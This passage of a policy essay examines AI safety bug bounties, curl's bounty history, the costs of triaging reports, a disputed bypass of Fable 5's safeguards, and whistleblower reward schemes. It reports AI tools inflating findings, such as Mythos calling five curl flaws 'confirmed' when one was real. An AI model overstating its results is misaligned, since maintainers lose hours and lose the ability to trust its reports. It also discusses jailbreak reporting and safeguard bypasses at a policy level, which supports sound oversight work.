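The number of finders in a standing bounty is unlikely to stay constant. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, by Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, examined 35 public programmes on HackerOne between late 2013 and early 2016. Discoveries usually peaked within weeks of launch, then declined roughly in proportion to 1/*t*^0.4, where *t* is the time since launch. At that rate, a programme receives about 37% as many reports in its twelfth month as in its first. There were exceptions, such as Twitter, whose rate of discovery stayed almost constant.

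For each new programme that opened in a given month, existing programmes received about 1.2 fewer reports each. Older programmes lost less than younger ones, possibly because they had fewer active finders left to lose. Maillart and colleagues had expected the older ones to lose the most. Finders had reason to move, because their expected payoff rose slightly with each further bug if they spread their work across several programmes.

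Reports may have declined only because finders had used up the easy bugs, in which case they would still discover a newly degraded safeguard quickly. But if finders had left, the failure could go unnoticed for a long time. The study had no data on hours, so it could not separate the two causes. In the worst case, the number of finders would drop from four a month to about 1.5 after a year. The average delay in the middle row would then grow from 5 months to 13, and the chance of an undetected failure after a long silence would rise from 25% to 67%.

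This is a particular problem for older AI models that customers still use. Finders have more to gain from a newly released model, and OpenAI's biology programme stopped covering GPT-5.5 in July 2026. Maillart and colleagues recommend recruiting new finders, drawing attention to major updates and raising rewards temporarily. Automated tests could fill some of the gap because they don't depend on finders' interest, but somebody still has to run them.

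### What an operator would need to publish

An outsider can't estimate *d* from the size of a reward and the fact that nobody has won it. To make an unclaimed bounty count as evidence, the operator would need to publish:

- the model versions, access channels and safeguard settings that finders tested, with dates, and any changes since;
- how many people were active in each month, and how many hours they spent, with the method of estimation;
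- how many independent attempts they made, counting one person's series of adapted prompts as one;
- how many reports the operator received, accepted and rejected, with reasons, including partial successes, duplicates and failures it ruled out of scope;
- how often comparable finders detected a planted fault or broke a deliberately weakened version, and how often they broke a version the operator considers acceptable.

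The monthly figures matter because a total of 3,000 hours could all date from the first few weeks.

Public reports often omit the figures needed to interpret an unclaimed reward. Kaur reviewed nine public documents on frontier models and found only one result that gave exact counts of both harmful outcomes and trials. Anthropic published most of the participation figures for its prototype test, but not a detection rate for known weaknesses. Only OpenAI could release such figures for its confidential biology bounty.

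## Checking reports: false, trivial and disputed findings

A bounty that attracts more finders also attracts more worthless reports, and someone has to read every report to tell which are worthless. The best-documented case is curl, a free program for moving data over the internet. A small team maintains it, and phones, cars, televisions and servers contain perhaps thirty billion copies.

### How curl's bounty ended

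curl opened its bounty in April 2019. HackerOne hosted it free of charge, and the Internet Bug Bounty, a project that rewards people who find flaws in open-source software, paid the finders. By the time the bounty closed on 31 January 2026, it had led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities for over $100,000 in rewards, or about $1,150 each.

False reports had always been common. Of the first 415 reports curl received, 64 were vulnerabilities, 77 were mostly ordinary bugs, and the other 66% were neither. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, had not minded much, because reports pasted from a scanner were easy to spot.

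Reports written with language models took longer to dismiss. In December 2023 a finder with a decent reputation on HackerOne reported a memory error, in good English and with a proposed fix. Stenberg read the code three times in 19 minutes without finding the error. He then questioned the finder repeatedly and closed the report that afternoon.

In earlier years, curl confirmed more than 15% of the reports it received, but in 2025 it confirmed less than 5%. Stenberg blamed machine-written reports, a decline in the human ones, and finders who argued at length that their bug was critical but would not help fix it. The team wrote in the notice ending the bounty that rewards create "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith" (quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*).

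The curl team also moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, and the flood of reports subsided. But the team could not publish rejected reports or label machine-written ones on GitHub, so it returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without offering rewards.

Reports then rose to more than one a day by late May, twice the 2025 rate and four to five times the 2024 rate, according to Stenberg's *curl up 2026 summary* (2026). This time they were mostly good. daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), a summary of an April post by Stenberg, puts the confirmed share back at about 15–16%, even though nearly every report showed signs of AI assistance. By November, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, almost as many as in the nearly seven years when it paid for them.

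### Whether ending the rewards helped

Ending payments may have reduced the false reports, which would explain the quiet February. But curl also changed platforms in the same week, and Stenberg wasn't sure which change had made the difference.

The later recovery in quality probably had little to do with rewards. When someone asked what curl had done differently, Stenberg, who posts as bagder (2026), replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". Dozens of large projects, including the Linux kernel, Firefox and Django, described the same trend in a poll he ran, and a decision at curl can't explain what happened at all of them.

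Money alone doesn't explain the bad year either. HackerOne compared curl with other open-source programmes that paid bounties, such as Ruby, Node and Rails, and found that their report numbers stayed flat or fell slightly while curl's rose sharply. Stenberg still suspects that the money explains a big part of the rise, but he doesn't know why curl suffered more than the others.

The curl case shows that a famous project could get plenty of valid reports in 2026 without paying for them, but it would be a mistake to expect the same for AI safeguards. Anyone can use an AI tool to search curl's public source code for vulnerabilities and get public credit for a confirmed one. Someone who breaks a safeguard under a non-disclosure agreement gets no public credit, so payment matters more.

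Good reports also created a new problem because they took more work to resolve than bad ones. A team can close a false report and ban its author, but a real flaw needs a patch, a search for when it first appeared, and a public advisory. By May, Stenberg was spending almost all his working days on this. Throughout July, curl accepted vulnerability reports only from customers with support contracts. Since 26 October, it has asked finders to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, where outsiders can help to assess them. Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit the flaws before users get a fix.

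Other programmes have changed too. The Internet Bug Bounty paused, GitHub split its programme, and Google froze reports on open-source products from 1 October 2026.

Invalid reports were a problem for bug-bounty platforms before language models existed. Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags (2016), in *Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms*, cite an invalid-report rate of 34.5% for public programmes on Bugcrowd between January 2013 and June 2015. On HackerOne, the rate was 54% before the platform let clients restrict who could report and how often, and then fell to around 25%.

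### What a valid finding costs

If *R* is the reward, *K* the cost of triage per report and *v* the share of reports that are valid, each valid finding costs the operator

*R* + *K*/*v*

Suppose triage takes three hours per report at $60 an hour, so *K* is $180. With curl's average reward of $1,150, a valid finding costs $2,350 if 15% of reports are valid. If only 5% are valid, it costs $4,750, and about three-quarters of that is triage, which an operator would miss if it tracked only its reward budget.

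The formula undervalues reports because it treats every unconfirmed one as waste. About 43% of the reports curl received earlier in 2026 described ordinary bugs, many of them worth fixing. The formula also understates the total cost because it leaves out repairs. A small team may run out of hours before money. If checking a report takes three hours, one report a day takes 21 hours a week, whatever share is valid.

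False reports multiply when they take little effort to submit. A finder who cares only about money should report a suspected failure whenever the chance of acceptance exceeds *e*/*R*, where *e* is the dollar cost of the effort to write it up and *R* is the reward. For a $5,000 reward and $20 of effort, that threshold is 0.4%. If an AI tool cuts the effort to $1, the threshold drops to 0.02%. Cheap analysis of public data has probably contributed to the surge in data-driven qui tam suits in the same way.

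An operator can raise the bar by requiring a deposit *D*, which it returns if the report is valid and keeps otherwise. The finder should then submit only if the chance of acceptance *p* satisfies

*p* > (*D* + *e*) / (*R* + *D*)

If a report takes $20 of effort and the reward is $5,000, a $100 deposit raises the chance of acceptance needed to make submitting worthwhile from 0.4% to about 2.4%. That would stop people from submitting everything a tool produces, but it would not ensure good reports. Raising the minimum chance to 15% would require a deposit of about $860.

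A high bar isn't always desirable. If a valid finding is worth $15,000 more to the operator than the reward, a report that costs $180 to check is worth reading when it has at least a 1.2% chance of being valid. Ignoring income from lost deposits, a deposit of about $40 would set the bar at that level, and a deposit of $100 would turn away some reports worth reading. For failures that could help someone build a weapon, an operator should accept a very low share of valid reports.

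The same deposit deters far more people when the reward is small. For a $250 payment, the average in OpenAI's public safety bounty, a $100 deposit raises the chance of success that makes a report worth filing from 8% to 34%. Success means that the operator accepts the report, not just that the failure is real. A finder who has seen a safeguard fail, but expects the operator to accept only 30% of real failures, would therefore keep quiet.

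Deposits also give the operator a reason to reject reports, because it keeps the deposit on each one it rejects. An independent platform could hold the deposits and rule on disputes, though it also couldn't rely on fees from the operator.

Stenberg considered an entry fee for curl but decided that dropping the rewards was simpler. Taking payments from many countries is a burden, some people would demand refunds, and a fee would keep out some people who had found real flaws. Laszka and colleagues mention an earlier proposal to charge finders the cost of processing their reports, which nobody had adopted because it would deter too many people.

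### Why finders don't check their own reports

A finder can usually check a suspected failure more cheaply than the operator can, but has little reason to. Suppose someone has ten suspected flaws, two of them real, and each takes an hour to check. At $60 an hour, checking them all costs $600. Submitting all ten unchecked earns the same two rewards and leaves the operator to identify the eight false ones.

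Laszka and colleagues model this. Finders divide their time between searching and checking, and the operator pays only for valid reports. Checking takes time and never adds a valid report, so finders who want to maximise their earnings do none. A larger reward makes them search longer but doesn't make them check.

The researchers compare three remedies. An accuracy threshold admits only finders whose past reports were valid often enough. A rate limit caps the number of reports each person can send. Under what they call a "validation reward", the operator raises its bounties but deducts a fixed amount for each invalid report. In the example above, a deduction of more than $75 would make checking worthwhile, because each check costs $60 and has an 80% chance of avoiding the deduction.

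In their numerical example, one flaw in five is real and all finders are equally good at checking. The accuracy threshold raises the operator's net benefit by 70%, the deduction by 69% and the rate limit by 55%. When they add a second group of finders who are slower at checking, the gains fall to 31% for the threshold, 52% for the deduction and 13% for the rate limit. The deduction then does best because it lets each finder check as much as is worthwhile for them, whereas the threshold holds everyone to the same standard.

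The percentages come from invented parameters, so the ranking of the policies matters more than the numbers. A badly set rate limit left the operator worse off than having no policy. When rewards were low, none of the policies helped, and strict ones drove finders away. Programmes that pay only a few hundred dollars may have the same problem.

The model omits a practical weakness of the deduction. An operator can deduct money only from someone who has earned some, so a person who sends only false reports from new accounts loses nothing. Requiring a deposit would stop that person, but honest newcomers would also have to put down money first.

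### What each screen loses

Every method of keeping out false reports also keeps out some real ones.

| Screen | Reports it mainly removes | Honest reports it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducible proof | Invented failures | Real failures that the finder saw once or can't demonstrate |
| Accuracy record | Those from people who are often wrong | Those from newcomers, and from people who take on uncertain cases |
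| Rate limit | Mass submissions | Those from unusually productive finders |
| Invitation | Those from strangers | Those from ordinary users and unknown experts |
| Deposit | Long shots | Those from people short of money or unsure of fair treatment |
| Automated triage | Anything that fails a fixed test | Failures of a kind the test's designers did not expect |

Reproductions work well as proof of software flaws. In September 2026 a researcher at Anthropic reported one of the worst curl vulnerabilities in a long time and supplied a complete working reproduction. The team confirmed it within hours. Stenberg advises finders to include a script that triggers the flaw, since otherwise the maintainers have to write one.

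But a reproducible flaw can still be trivial. In November Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that looks for vulnerabilities in open-source software, sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities with reproductions. Stenberg reports that the team confirmed five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three weren't bugs at all, and one had the facts backwards, so its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it described. curl had recently become stricter about what it calls a vulnerability, which explains some of the downgrades. Still, nobody was seeking a reward, so payment isn't the only cause of exaggerated severity.

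A finder's reputation is an imperfect way to screen reports. The person who filed the false report of December 2023 had a decent record. A strict requirement for past success with the same project would also exclude most people who report to curl, because they have never reported to it before.

The loss from excluding people can be large even if each of them would have found little. Laszka and colleagues cite an experiment in which 30 people reviewed a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. No one found them all, but a random half of the group would together have found all seven about 95% of the time. An operator that invites only its three best finders may therefore miss flaws that a larger group of weaker finders would catch.

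Automated triage suits questions with a definite answer. When people propose changes to curl's code, about 200 automated jobs test them before a maintainer reviews them. Judging a supposed vulnerability is harder. In May, Anthropic's Mythos model listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in curl, and after several hours of work the curl team agreed that one was real.

An operator can estimate how many real findings automated triage rejects by having a person reread a random sample of the rejected reports. If two in a sample of 100 are real, and the system has rejected 5,000 reports, it has probably rejected about 100 real findings. This method can't measure how many findings are lost by requiring deposits or invitations, because those findings are never submitted.

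### Why jailbreaks are harder to check

A model may give a forbidden answer once and refuse the next time, whereas a vulnerability in ordinary software usually behaves the same way each time someone triggers it under the same conditions. If a jailbreak works on 10% of attempts, someone who tests it ten times has a 35% chance of never seeing it work and wrongly rejecting the report. They would need 29 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. OpenAI's 50% reproducibility rule avoids this repeated testing by excluding such failures.

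The filters may also change between the report and the check, so a true report can look false. The operator can settle the matter from its own records if they still exist. Anthropic keeps customers' Fable 5 conversations for 30 days, partly to study jailbreaks, so it could look up the responses the finder received, but not if the report waits in a queue for more than a month.

Somebody must then decide whether the answer is dangerous. A model can confidently give instructions that would never work, and a general triage worker can't tell them from instructions that would. Anthropic's draft severity scale gives a jailbreak a lower score if an attacker would need expertise to tell useful answers from wrong ones. The operator also needs an expert to apply that rule. If expert review costs $600 per report and 5% of reports are valid, triage alone costs $12,000 per valid finding.

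The scale would be a poor basis for rewards because it measures danger against the tools available at the time of assessment. The same jailbreak loses points as competing models improve, so an operator that took three months to assess a report could owe less for it. Scoring each report against the tools available on the day it was submitted would remove the problem.

People who agree on the facts may still disagree about severity. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes four measures: how many kinds of request a jailbreak works on, whether it keeps working through a long conversation or an agent's task, how dangerous the resulting content is, and how many people could obtain or reproduce it. Anthropic's scale has no separate score for long tasks, but it has one for how much work an attacker must do to turn the jailbreak into an attack. Two competent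 reviewers using different scales could therefore rank the same pair of jailbreaks in opposite orders.

For testing safety claims, it would be better to judge whether a safeguard failed separately from how dangerous the failure was. An operator could pay a modest fixed amount for showing that a safeguard did not work as the operator claimed, and add a bonus that depends on the danger. The finder would then have less to lose in a dispute about severity, and the operator would have to record even harmless failures.

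### The dispute over Fable 5

The Amazon bypass of Fable 5, described earlier, led to a dispute over how serious it was. A source close to Anthropic said the company had told the US government about the model's release several times beforehand and the government had not objected. On the night of Thursday 11 June 2026, two days after the launch, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called officials about its researchers' report. At least five other companies called that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

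Officials spent hours on Friday trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. That evening the government imposed export controls, which barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. By about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

The two sides give different accounts of that day. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down without detailing the threat. A source familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and said the government would not have issued the order if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, similarly said the government had acted "reluctantly" after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to repair the safeguard or pull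 the model, according to Tom's Hardware.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected to both the evidence and the remedy. The company had received only a verbal account from the government. It reviewed a report that it believed to be the source, and found that the model had identified a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without any bypass. Anthropic also said that it had never promised perfect safeguards, and argued that a general standard of recalling models over one narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases.

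Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bug bounty and now runs Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's request. She told *The Atlantic* that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she argued that the model had done routine defensive work, and that removing this ability would make the model worse at repairing software.

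More than 100 security leaders signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. SC Media quotes their view that models of this class are "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had not read the report. Their letter is good evidence of what defenders want from AI models, but not of how serious this bypass was.

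Anthropic's later tests on weaker models support its view of the danger. The company's first statement did not mention that, in one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, but all eight other models that Anthropic tested could do the same. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a large stake in the result.

Anthropic's position on whether the safeguard had failed is weaker. In the talks on 12 June, its officials maintained that the bypass did not show a flaw in the safety systems. By 30 June the company was describing it as a way to reach behaviour that the filters block as a precaution. A filter that lets through something its operator set it to block has failed, even if no harm follows. But the bypass did not contradict Anthropic's published claims that nobody had found a universal jailbreak and that these safeguards were more effective than earlier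 ones. Most plausibly, the bypass was real, posed little danger and did not make a safety claim false.

Fable 5 returned on 1 July with the new filter. Moussouris had predicted that any attempted fix would only weaken the model for defenders. The filter does make the model less useful to programmers, but it also stops the reported technique almost every time. Anthropic says that CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, examined both the new safeguards and the old ones, whose failure had led to the order, and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

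If Anthropic's comparison with other models is right, the finding that took Fable 5 off the market for nearly three weeks would probably score zero on the company's draft scale. Anthropic published the scale after the dispute, and it suits the company's side, though Amazon is also helping to draft it.

No independent party had checked the report before the government acted. CNAS wrote on 26 June that the severity was still disputed, and proposed that CAISI and the National Security Agency run a permanent process for such cases. They would receive reports, reproduce the jailbreak and its variants, test them on other companies' models and rate the danger before the government chose a response.

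In ordinary software, such disagreements can go to MITRE, which rules on disputes over the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. In December 2025 curl fixed a minor bug that hardly anyone could have encountered, but refused to list it in the catalogue. The finder appealed to MITRE, which asked curl for its reasons in February, May and June 2026 and agreed with curl on 24 June. The dispute took more than four months to settle, whereas the government took about a day to act against Fable 5. A body that judges jailbreaks would need to produce a provisional rating within days. It could do so only if it already had access to the models, experts on call and the finder's original conversations.

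## Rewards for whistleblowers

Only an insider is likely to know if staff skipped a pre-launch test that the operator reported running, because the released model behaves the same whether or not the test ran. Insiders are also the only people likely to know if monitoring alerts go unread or a filter is switched off on an internal route.

When an employee reports such a failure to a manager, the operator decides what to do about it. Employees, former employees and contractors can take that decision away from the operator by reporting the failure to an authority.

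Reporting can be very expensive. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in vested shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

The law can encourage employees to report in two ways. Protection from retaliation reduces what they lose by reporting, because it makes punishing them illegal and compensates them if they are punished anyway. A reward pays them for the information, whether or not anyone retaliated. Most of the new AI laws and bills offer only protection. To get a reward, AI staff in the United States have to fit their case into schemes that Congress wrote for other kinds of wrongdoing. The largest of these, apart from qui tam, covers securities fraud.

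### How the SEC scheme works

After the financial crisis, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, to pay whistleblowers. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) sets out the conditions for payment.

The whistleblower must volunteer original information, which means reporting something from their own knowledge or analysis before the SEC or certain other bodies ask about the subject. Outsiders can also qualify if they work out something the SEC did not know.

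A whistleblower can stay anonymous by reporting through a lawyer, but must reveal their identity to the SEC to collect an award, as Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Blowing the Whistle as an AI Employee* explains. The SEC does not publish anything that could identify the whistleblower.

The SEC then has to bring a successful case with monetary sanctions above $1 million, and its staff must have used the information. A whistleblower whose tip was accurate still gets nothing if the staff built the case from other sources.

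The awards in a case total between 10% and 30% of the money collected. The SEC presumes the full 30% if that is $5 million or less and the whistleblower did nothing that counts against them. Otherwise, it weighs how significant the information was and how much the whistleblower helped. Reporting internally first can raise the percentage.

Suppose the SEC fines an operator $10 million and collects $8 million. A sole whistleblower with a clean record would get 30% of the amount collected, or $2.4 million. If the SEC cut the share to 20% because the person waited too long, the award would fall to $1.6 million. The whistleblower would get nothing from a $900,000 fine, or from a large fine that the SEC could not collect. In 2025, the SEC granted one whistleblower an award but had collected none of the fine by that date.

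In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, the SEC reduced eight awards for unreasonable delay and four because the whistleblower had taken part in the misconduct or profited from it. Outten & Golden (2026), a law firm that represents employees, describes a July 2026 order that paid about $1 million, less than the full 30%, because of late reporting. An engineer who turned off a filter on a manager's instructions and reported it a year later could have an award reduced for both reasons.

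People whose main job is compliance or internal audit can in most cases claim a reward only if 120 days have passed since they raised the matter internally. An operator might well argue that this rule covers someone who checks whether the company follows its own safety framework.

### When a false safety claim is securities fraud

The scheme pays for reports of securities law violations, so a false safety claim qualifies only if it misleads investors about something material. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The SEC must also show fault, from negligence to intent depending on the charge.

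Suppose an operator says in a share prospectus that all its models run behind filters against weapons misuse, but its managers know the filters are off in a product that brings in a third of its revenue. An insider with the configuration records would have a strong case. If the filters were off only in a small trial product that nobody had misused, investors might reasonably not care, even though the claim would still be false.

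The gap on Anthropic's contractor platforms would probably have been closer to the small trial product, since the company found no clearly concerning misuse.

The scheme is poorly suited to safeguards that degrade. A statement that was true when the operator made it doesn't become fraud just because the safeguard later stops working, and US courts differ on whether companies must update such statements. A fraud case is much easier to make once the operator repeats the old claim in a new filing. An employee who knows that a filter no longer works might therefore have to wait for the next filing to have anything to report to the SEC.

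Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, a law firm that makes its money representing whistleblowers, notes that the scheme can cover a private company that has filed Form D, the notice of a share sale exempt from full registration. The firm also lists discrepancies "between public statements and internal reality" as possible violations, though a discrepancy would still have to matter to investors.

The SEC has brought few cases about AI claims, and the best-known involve companies that exaggerated what their AI could do. In March 2024 it fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, for false statements about their use of AI. The fines totaled $400,000, far below the threshold for a whistleblower award. By March 2026 the SEC had charged only one AI-related fraud under its current chairman, Paul Atkins, according to *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026) by the law firm Debevoise. The firm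 still expects scrutiny because SEC examiners have made the accuracy of companies' statements about AI a priority.

### Awards and the slowdown of 2025–26

The SEC awarded just over $60 million to 48 people in fiscal 2025. In fiscal 2026 it made 65 awards totalling more than $158 million, as Smoak (2026) reports in *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*. The average award therefore rose from about $1.25 million to $2.4 million.

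In the first quarter, by contrast, the SEC denied all 24 claims it decided, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*. On 10 August the same outlet reported that total payouts were only marginally higher than in 2025 and that the average award had reached a historic low (Wang's *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size*). Much of the year's money must therefore have come in its last few weeks. One or two large awards can produce such a jump, so the recovery may not last.

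Most people who claim an award don't get one. Global Investigations Review's *“Disturbing” Drop in Whistleblower Payouts Alarms Lawyers* (2026) puts the denial rate for the previous year above 85%, which matches the SEC's count of 275 people denied and 48 paid. Former agency lawyers told the publication that the administration had turned against whistleblowers. But a high denial rate doesn't prove the SEC rejected good claims, because anyone can apply when it announces a successful case, including people whose tips its staff never saw.

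The SEC received about 27,000 tips in fiscal 2025, about 12,000 of them from two people. Excluding those 12,000, it received roughly 300 tips for each of its 48 awards. This is only a rough guide to the odds of an award, because the awards were for tips from earlier years.

Fewer enforcement cases will eventually mean fewer awards. *SEC's Enforcement Slowdown May Raise Oversight Questions* (Hodgkins, Abecassis and Haller, 2026) reports that the SEC brought 67 actions in the first half of fiscal 2026, compared with 201 a year earlier. The pace then picked up, and the SEC (2026) reported 235 standalone actions for the full year. SEC chairman Atkins said that such counts are not the most telling measure of enforcement. He has also argued that the reward scheme creates "perverse incentives", as quoted in *Trump’s SEC Is Moving to Silence Investor Whistleblowers* (Jacobin, 2026), a left-wing magazine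 article that strongly opposes the changes to the scheme.

For an AI employee certain to lose $2 million in shares by reporting, an average award in 2026 would have justified reporting only if the chance of getting it was above about 82%. If the employee put the risk of losing the shares at one in three, the required chance would fall to about 27%. With a certain loss and a 20% chance of an award, the award would have to be at least $10 million. If the award were 20% of the money collected, the SEC would need to collect $50 million from the operator. The scheme is therefore much more attractive to someone who has already left and sold their shares than to a current employee.

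### What AI laws offer

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, comes closest to dealing with false safety claims directly. It bars developers of frontier models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. It also bars the largest developers from making such statements about their compliance with their own safety frameworks. The law exempts statements that were reasonable at the time and made in good faith.

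The law protects employees who report a violation to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power to act. Employees who have reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law don't have to show that a catastrophe is likely. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report.

These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. If those employees report a danger that doesn't violate the law, they are protected only if they have reason to believe it could contribute to a catastrophe, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Panellists quoted in Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *KKC Tech Analyst Highlights Urgent Gaps in AI Regulation and Whistleblower Law* (2025) criticised both limits.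 California's general whistleblower law does protect other employees who report illegal conduct. SB 53 probably wouldn't cover a model that handles conversations about self-harm worse than its operator claims.

SB 53 pays whistleblowers no reward, and it caps penalties at $1 million per violation. If California paid a whistleblower 30% of a single maximum penalty, the reward would be $300,000, far less than the value of the shares Kokotajlo risked.

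New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. It has no whistleblower section, so staff would rely on the state's general labour law, which is unusually broad. That law covers former employees and contractors, and protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety even if nobody has broken a law.

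No equivalent federal law covers private AI companies. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate on 15 May 2025, and it went to committee. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues also found whistleblower protections in a bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act. All three were still proposals in August, and Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), which is selective, listed no enacted AI whistleblower law.

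Grassley's bill would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a violation of federal law or a substantial and specific danger. An employee would have to show only that the report contributed to the employer's retaliation, and could get the job back and receive double back pay. For $200,000 in lost salary, that would be $400,000 plus interest. Because the money compensates for retaliation, someone who reported the same failure and kept their job would get nothing.

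Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues support the bill in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2026) but identify several gaps. The bill protects reports of a danger only if the company failed to "appropriately respond" to it, but doesn't define an appropriate response. An operator that held a few meetings about a broken safeguard could argue that it had responded and that the employee therefore had no protection. The bill is also unclear about lost shares, which may be worth more to the employee than the salary.

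The bill also wouldn't cover staff at independent organisations that test models under an agreement with the developer. Such a tester might notice that an operator had reported only its favourable results. The bill's ban on retaliation wouldn't stop the operator from ending the tester's access, because the operator doesn't employ the tester.

The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive covers breaches of the AI Act from 2 August 2026. It protects contractors, former staff and shareholders as well as employees. The European Commission's AI Office opened an anonymous reporting channel in November 2025. Neither the directive nor the channel offers payment.

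| Law or bill | Status | Who it protects | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Employees who work on critical safety risks | None |
| New York labour law | In force | Employees, former employees and contractors | None |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Proposed | Employees, former employees and contractors | None |
| EU whistleblower directive | Covers AI Act breaches since August 2026 | Workers in a broad sense, including contractors | None |
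| SEC scheme | In force | People who report securities violations to the SEC | 10–30% of money collected |

Congress has considered rewarding people who report one AI-related problem, violations of export controls. congress.wiki's *Stop Stealing Our Chips Act* summarises a bill that would pay for original information about these violations, such as chip smuggling, from a fund that receives 10–30% of the fines collected. The bill would not reward someone who reported that a model's safeguards were switched off.

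### Whether money brings insiders forward

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004 to identify who first revealed each one. Employees did so in about 17% of cases, auditors in 10% and the SEC in 7%.

"Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?" compared health care with other industries to test whether money encourages employees to report fraud. The US government pays for much of the country's health care, so employees there can often bring qui tam suits, in which they sue on the government's behalf for a share of the money recovered. Employees revealed 41% of the frauds in health care and 14% elsewhere. Other differences between the industries could explain some of the gap. The paper found no sign that the stronger incentives had produced more frivolous suits.

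They also found that 82% of the employee whistleblowers whose names became public said they had been dismissed, had resigned under pressure or had been given significantly different duties. These employees worked at companies accused of major fraud, so the figure may not apply to someone who reports a smaller problem.

*Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) comes closer to isolating the effect of money. It compares about 5,000 qui tam suits across federal appeals courts whose rulings made it easier or harder for whistleblowers to win a payment. Where the expected payment was higher, people filed more suits, and the government investigated them for longer, joined more of them and settled a larger share. The larger share of settlements suggests that the money did not mainly attract weak cases.

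Rewards may also prevent fraud, since managers who know a colleague could be paid to report them have more reason not to commit it. Berger and Lee (2022) tested this in *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* Some companies already faced paid whistleblowers before 2010, because state pension funds owned their shares and state laws rewarded people who exposed fraud against those funds. The SEC scheme was a much bigger change for other companies, and their likelihood of accounting fraud fell by 12–22% relative to the first group. Nobody can count undetected fraud directly, so the size of the fall is less certain than its direction.

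Deterrence could matter more for AI than the number of reports. An operator with a few hundred safety staff might go years without a whistleblower, and its managers might still decide against skipping a test because too many people would know. But all three studies concern fraud that can lead to large, well-established penalties. There is much less reason to expect the same effect where a false safety claim carries little or no penalty.

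### Rewards and false accusations

A large reward also tempts people to make false reports. In Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo's model (*Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud*, 2021), the right reward depends on how badly employers retaliate, how accurately courts separate true reports from false ones, and how severely courts punish liars.

A simplified version shows how these connect. An honest employee reports if

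*p* × *R* > *L*

where *p* is the chance that the authorities confirm a true report, *R* the reward and *L* the expected loss from retaliation. A dishonest employee who is about to be dismissed anyway has nothing to lose from retaliation, and will make a false report if

*f* × *R* > *q* × *F*

where *f* is the chance that a false report succeeds, *q* the chance that the liar is punished and *F* the punishment in money.

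If retaliation costs a whistleblower $500,000 and the authorities confirm half of true reports, the reward must exceed $1 million. If 5% of false reports succeed and 20% of liars are punished, a punishment of $250,000 is enough to make lying unprofitable. If retaliation costs twice as much, both the reward and the punishment must double.

The accuracy of the authorities matters even more. If they confirm only 40% of true reports and believe 15% of false ones, the reward has to exceed $1.25 million and the punishment for false reports has to reach almost $940,000. Few individuals could pay that, and the threat would frighten honest employees who aren't sure they can prove their case. Buccirossi and colleagues conclude that reward schemes don't work where courts are too inaccurate or punish false reports too lightly.

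Investigators could judge some allegations about AI safety claims much more accurately than others. They can check whether a filter was off between two dates from the configuration history. If the logs are missing, as they were on Anthropic's contractor platforms, the settings that disabled logging may still exist. An allegation that a company understates the danger of its model is much harder to judge, and honest experts may disagree about it. A reward scheme for AI should therefore start with acts that leave records, such as skipping tests, disabling filters and altering results.

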